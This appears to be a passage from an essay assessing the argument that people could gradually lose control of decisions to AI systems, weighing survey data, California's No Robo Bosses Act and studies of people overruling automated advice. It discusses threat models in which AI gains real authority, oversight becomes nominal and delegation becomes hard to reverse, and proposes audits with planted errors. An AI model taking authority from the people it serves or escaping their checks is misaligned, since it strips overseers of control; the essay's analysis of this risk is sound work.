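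Kulveit and colleagues think that the comparison with earlier technologies fails. Calculators took over arithmetic, but people still decided what to calculate, whereas AI systems can increasingly do both. If so, people who lose one kind of work to AI can't count on moving to a more demanding kind. But this depends on how much further AI improves. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. Slower progress would only delay the loss of control. But if progress stopped while people still made better decisions than AI in most fields, the first premise would be false for those fields.

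*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, conducted in May and June. Among respondents from companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% said their company was scaling AI agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. The share for smaller companies stayed at 22%. Respondents most often reported scaling agents in IT, knowledge management and software engineering. These figures don't measure decision power, since an agent that drafts answers for a person to approve counts as much as one that sends them. However, half of the respondents said that AI helps them make better decisions, and such advice can shift real authority even without an agent.

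Other surveys suggest that executives had delegated little to AI by early 2026. The National Bureau of Economic Research surveyed executives at about 6,000 companies in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia from November 2025 to January 2026. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) reports that 69% of the companies used some form of AI, but the executives used it for only about an hour and a half a week on average, and 28% of the executives didn't use it at all. AI can influence the decisions of executives who never use it only through subordinates who do.

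Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* reports a still lower estimate, based on US Census Bureau data from late 2025, that 11% of Americans used AI at work, down one percentage point. But the Census question covered only AI used "in producing goods and services", which may leave out uses such as bookkeeping or recruitment, and later surveys have found growth. In August 2026, the bank Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 small-business owners who had taken part in its training programme and were probably keener on new methods than most owners. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% used AI, up from 77% a year earlier. Only 18% of the users had fully integrated it into their core operations, and The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) gives the same figure for the share who used agents.

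If organisations that delegate outcompete the rest, the advantage should eventually appear in profits. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 37% of respondents attributed at least some of their company's operating profit to AI, about the same share as a year earlier, although many more large companies were scaling agents. Only about 6% attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI and described its effect as significant. About a fifth said that the cost of running AI had limited their use of it. Defenders of the argument can reply that new technologies often take years to pay off, and that a few very successful companies could drive out the others even if most saw no benefit. Both are possible, but these figures give the second premise little support so far.

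The strongest figures in favour of the premise come from small businesses. In a survey reported in PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring*, 57% of the businesses whose revenue grew in 2025 used AI frequently, compared with 29% of those whose revenue stayed about the same. PYMNTS warns that this does not show that AI caused the growth, since growing businesses may have more money and more reason to try new tools. The survey also contains some evidence against the premise, as nearly a quarter of the businesses said they had gained customers who specifically wanted a person to do the work.

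Companies can also hold a system back because they fear what it might do. This counts against the argument only if they can keep doing so while their rivals go ahead. If a developer delays a product for a few weeks and then releases it, this shows that competition allows some caution, but not how much.

### Watching a system one cannot trust

An employer who can't trust a subordinate has to supervise him, and the supervision may cost more than his work is worth. The same is true of an AI system that sometimes makes disastrous mistakes. This is a good objection to the third premise because it explains why companies might keep their checks, or not delegate at all, even if no law requires them to.

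Hendrycks expects a long record of good decisions to overcome this reluctance, though such a record is weak evidence about rare mistakes. If a system makes 1,000 independent decisions without an error, the upper limit on its error rate, with 95% confidence, is still about 0.3% (three divided by the number of decisions). If the worst error would cost $1 million, the expected loss could be as high as $3,000 per decision, while a three-minute check costs $2. A manager who drops the check after 1,000 good decisions is therefore taking a risk that her experience does not justify. She may do it anyway, because the savings are regular and a costly error may never happen.

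An AI guardrail like the one Bengio proposes would make checking easier, but it would return authority to people only if they understood it well enough to know when it is wrong.

The law can also reserve decisions for people. On 30 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the No Robo Bosses Act, which forbids employers to discipline or dismiss a worker solely on the output of an automated system. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026), the act takes effect on 1 July 2027. If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision, using either the information behind the output or other evidence, such as personnel records or interviews with witnesses. If that person can't corroborate it, the employer may not use the output to make the decision. The employer must also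 tell the worker in writing that it relied primarily on an automated system and that a person corroborated the result.

National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that examines time cards and identifies an employee as often absent. A person checks the employee's file and finds that he was on legally protected leave, so the employer can't use the software's output to dismiss him. TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) emphasises that it isn't enough for a manager to approve what the system recommends. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a law that required only a signature would protect formal authority. The duty to corroborate goes further because it requires the manager to find out something for herself, and her lack of information is what gives the system real authority.

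Control could still pass to AI systems under the law. A manager may corroborate a decision from the same records that the system used, and if those records are wrong, she will repeat its mistake. PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* mentions performance reviews as possible supporting evidence. If another AI system wrote the reviews, the manager would be using one automated judgement to confirm another. A manager looking for evidence to support a decision may also overlook evidence against it.

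The law also covers few decisions. Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in October 2025 because he considered its restrictions "overly broad", according to *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025). That bill would also have applied to hiring, promotions and the assignment of work, and to contractors. An employer in California may therefore let software decide who gets the best shifts or the hardest customers, and a worker's record will partly reflect those decisions if the employer later considers dismissing him. Such software is common. In an OECD survey cited in ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026), 90% of American managers said that their company had at least one tool for automated management, compared with 79% in Europe and 40% in Japan.

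California has also reserved some professional decisions for people. PYMNTS reports that another of the new laws bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement. According to Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers*, lawyers may not leave core work, such as drafting briefs, entirely to AI. Rules like these weaken the third premise because they discourage companies from dropping review and apply to every competitor in the state. A company that keeps its reviewers therefore doesn't fall behind a local rival that would otherwise have dismissed them. Rivals elsewhere can still undercut it, as in Critch's story, where countries with strict rules relax them or lose importance.

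### Taking decisions back

People who have delegated a decision can in principle take it back. Critch imagines that they eventually can't, because the automated companies supply so much of what people need that a government could shut them down only by fighting a civil war. Kulveit and colleagues describe a less dramatic way this could happen, in which companies stop training people for work they expect AI to take over. Suppose an insurer's software has settled all its claims for ten years, its experienced assessors have retired, and nobody has trained new ones. If the insurer then discovers a serious fault in the software, it may have to keep using it for a year or more while it rebuilds the department.

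Some businesses already say they rely on AI. Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026) reports that in a US Chamber of Commerce survey, 78% of the small businesses that use AI said limiting their access would slow their growth, and 75% said it would hurt their profits. The Chamber lobbies for business, and slower growth is much less serious than being unable to manage without AI. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 84% of the owners who use AI said it had not changed the size of their workforce. Most of them therefore probably still employ the people who did the work before, which would make it fairly easy to take decisions back from AI.

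How easy it is to reverse delegation matters for policy. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor argue against government measures that restrict an activity because of harm that has not yet happened. They accept that precaution is sometimes right but think it needs a stronger justification. Their argument is convincing if people can recognise a loss of control when it happens and undo it. If the insurer's situation became common, waiting for proof of harm could make the remedy much more expensive. Narayanan and Kapoor's opponents still have to show that this is likely, and the small businesses' answers do not show it.

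The last premise, that governments and markets will neglect people they no longer need, goes furthest beyond present experience. Kulveit and colleagues rely on the example of oil states, but Norway was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one despite large oil revenues since the 1970s. Strong institutions can apparently outlast a government's need for its citizens' taxes. Retired people are another counterexample. They do little paid work, yet politicians in most democracies try hard to please them because they vote.

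Kulveit and colleagues can reply that people still staff the courts, ministries and police in Norway, and can refuse orders. A government that needs thousands of officials and soldiers can't keep power if they all turn against it. That restraint would disappear if AI systems did their work, and the government could also use AI to detect and break up protests before they grew. The premise is therefore much more plausible for a country that has automated its army and police than for one that has automated only its offices. This suggests that the order in which a government automates its work matters as much as the speed.

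People might also lose influence without becoming poorer. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people live well on dividends or government payments while AI systems make a growing share of economic decisions. Economic growth would be high, and the usual statistics would not show this loss of influence. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose new statistics, such as the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems and the amount of money these systems spend without supervision.

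### How to tell who decides

Researchers have studied how often people overrule automated advice, mostly with systems much simpler than language models. In "Assessing Risk Assessment in Action" (2018), Megan Stevenson examined more than a million criminal cases in Kentucky, where a 2011 law required judges to consider a computed risk score when they set bail. The judges kept real authority over these decisions. They changed their practice significantly at first, then gradually returned to their old habits.

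Overruling a system is useful only if people do it in the right cases. In "A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop" (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a child-welfare hotline whose software sometimes displayed the wrong risk score. The staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's permission to depart from it. By contrast, in "Discretion in Hiring" (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 companies that used a test to rank job applicants, and found that managers who overruled the test more often hired worse employees on average. The hotline's staff may have done better because callers gave them information that the software lacked.

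These results count against the idea that people automatically defer to machines. They may not carry over to language models, which can give reasons for a recommendation as well as a score. Good reasons would help a manager notice a mistake, but persuasive bad ones would make her miss it. The hiring study also illustrates a difficulty in keeping people in control. If overruling a system usually makes things worse, a company will discourage it, and managers who rarely overrule the system will be less prepared to do so when they should.

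How often people approve an AI system's recommendations can't show by itself who has real authority. A manager who approves 99% may be signing without reading, or she may be checking carefully and finding that the system is right 99% of the time. A company could find out which by adding, say, 100 recommendations it knows to be wrong and stopping them before they take effect. If managers reject 80 of these, they are still deciding, but if they reject only five, the system has real authority over the kinds of decision tested. The planted errors would have to be ones that a careful manager could recognise with the time and information she normally has, because otherwise the test would show only that the errors couldn't be caught under those conditions.
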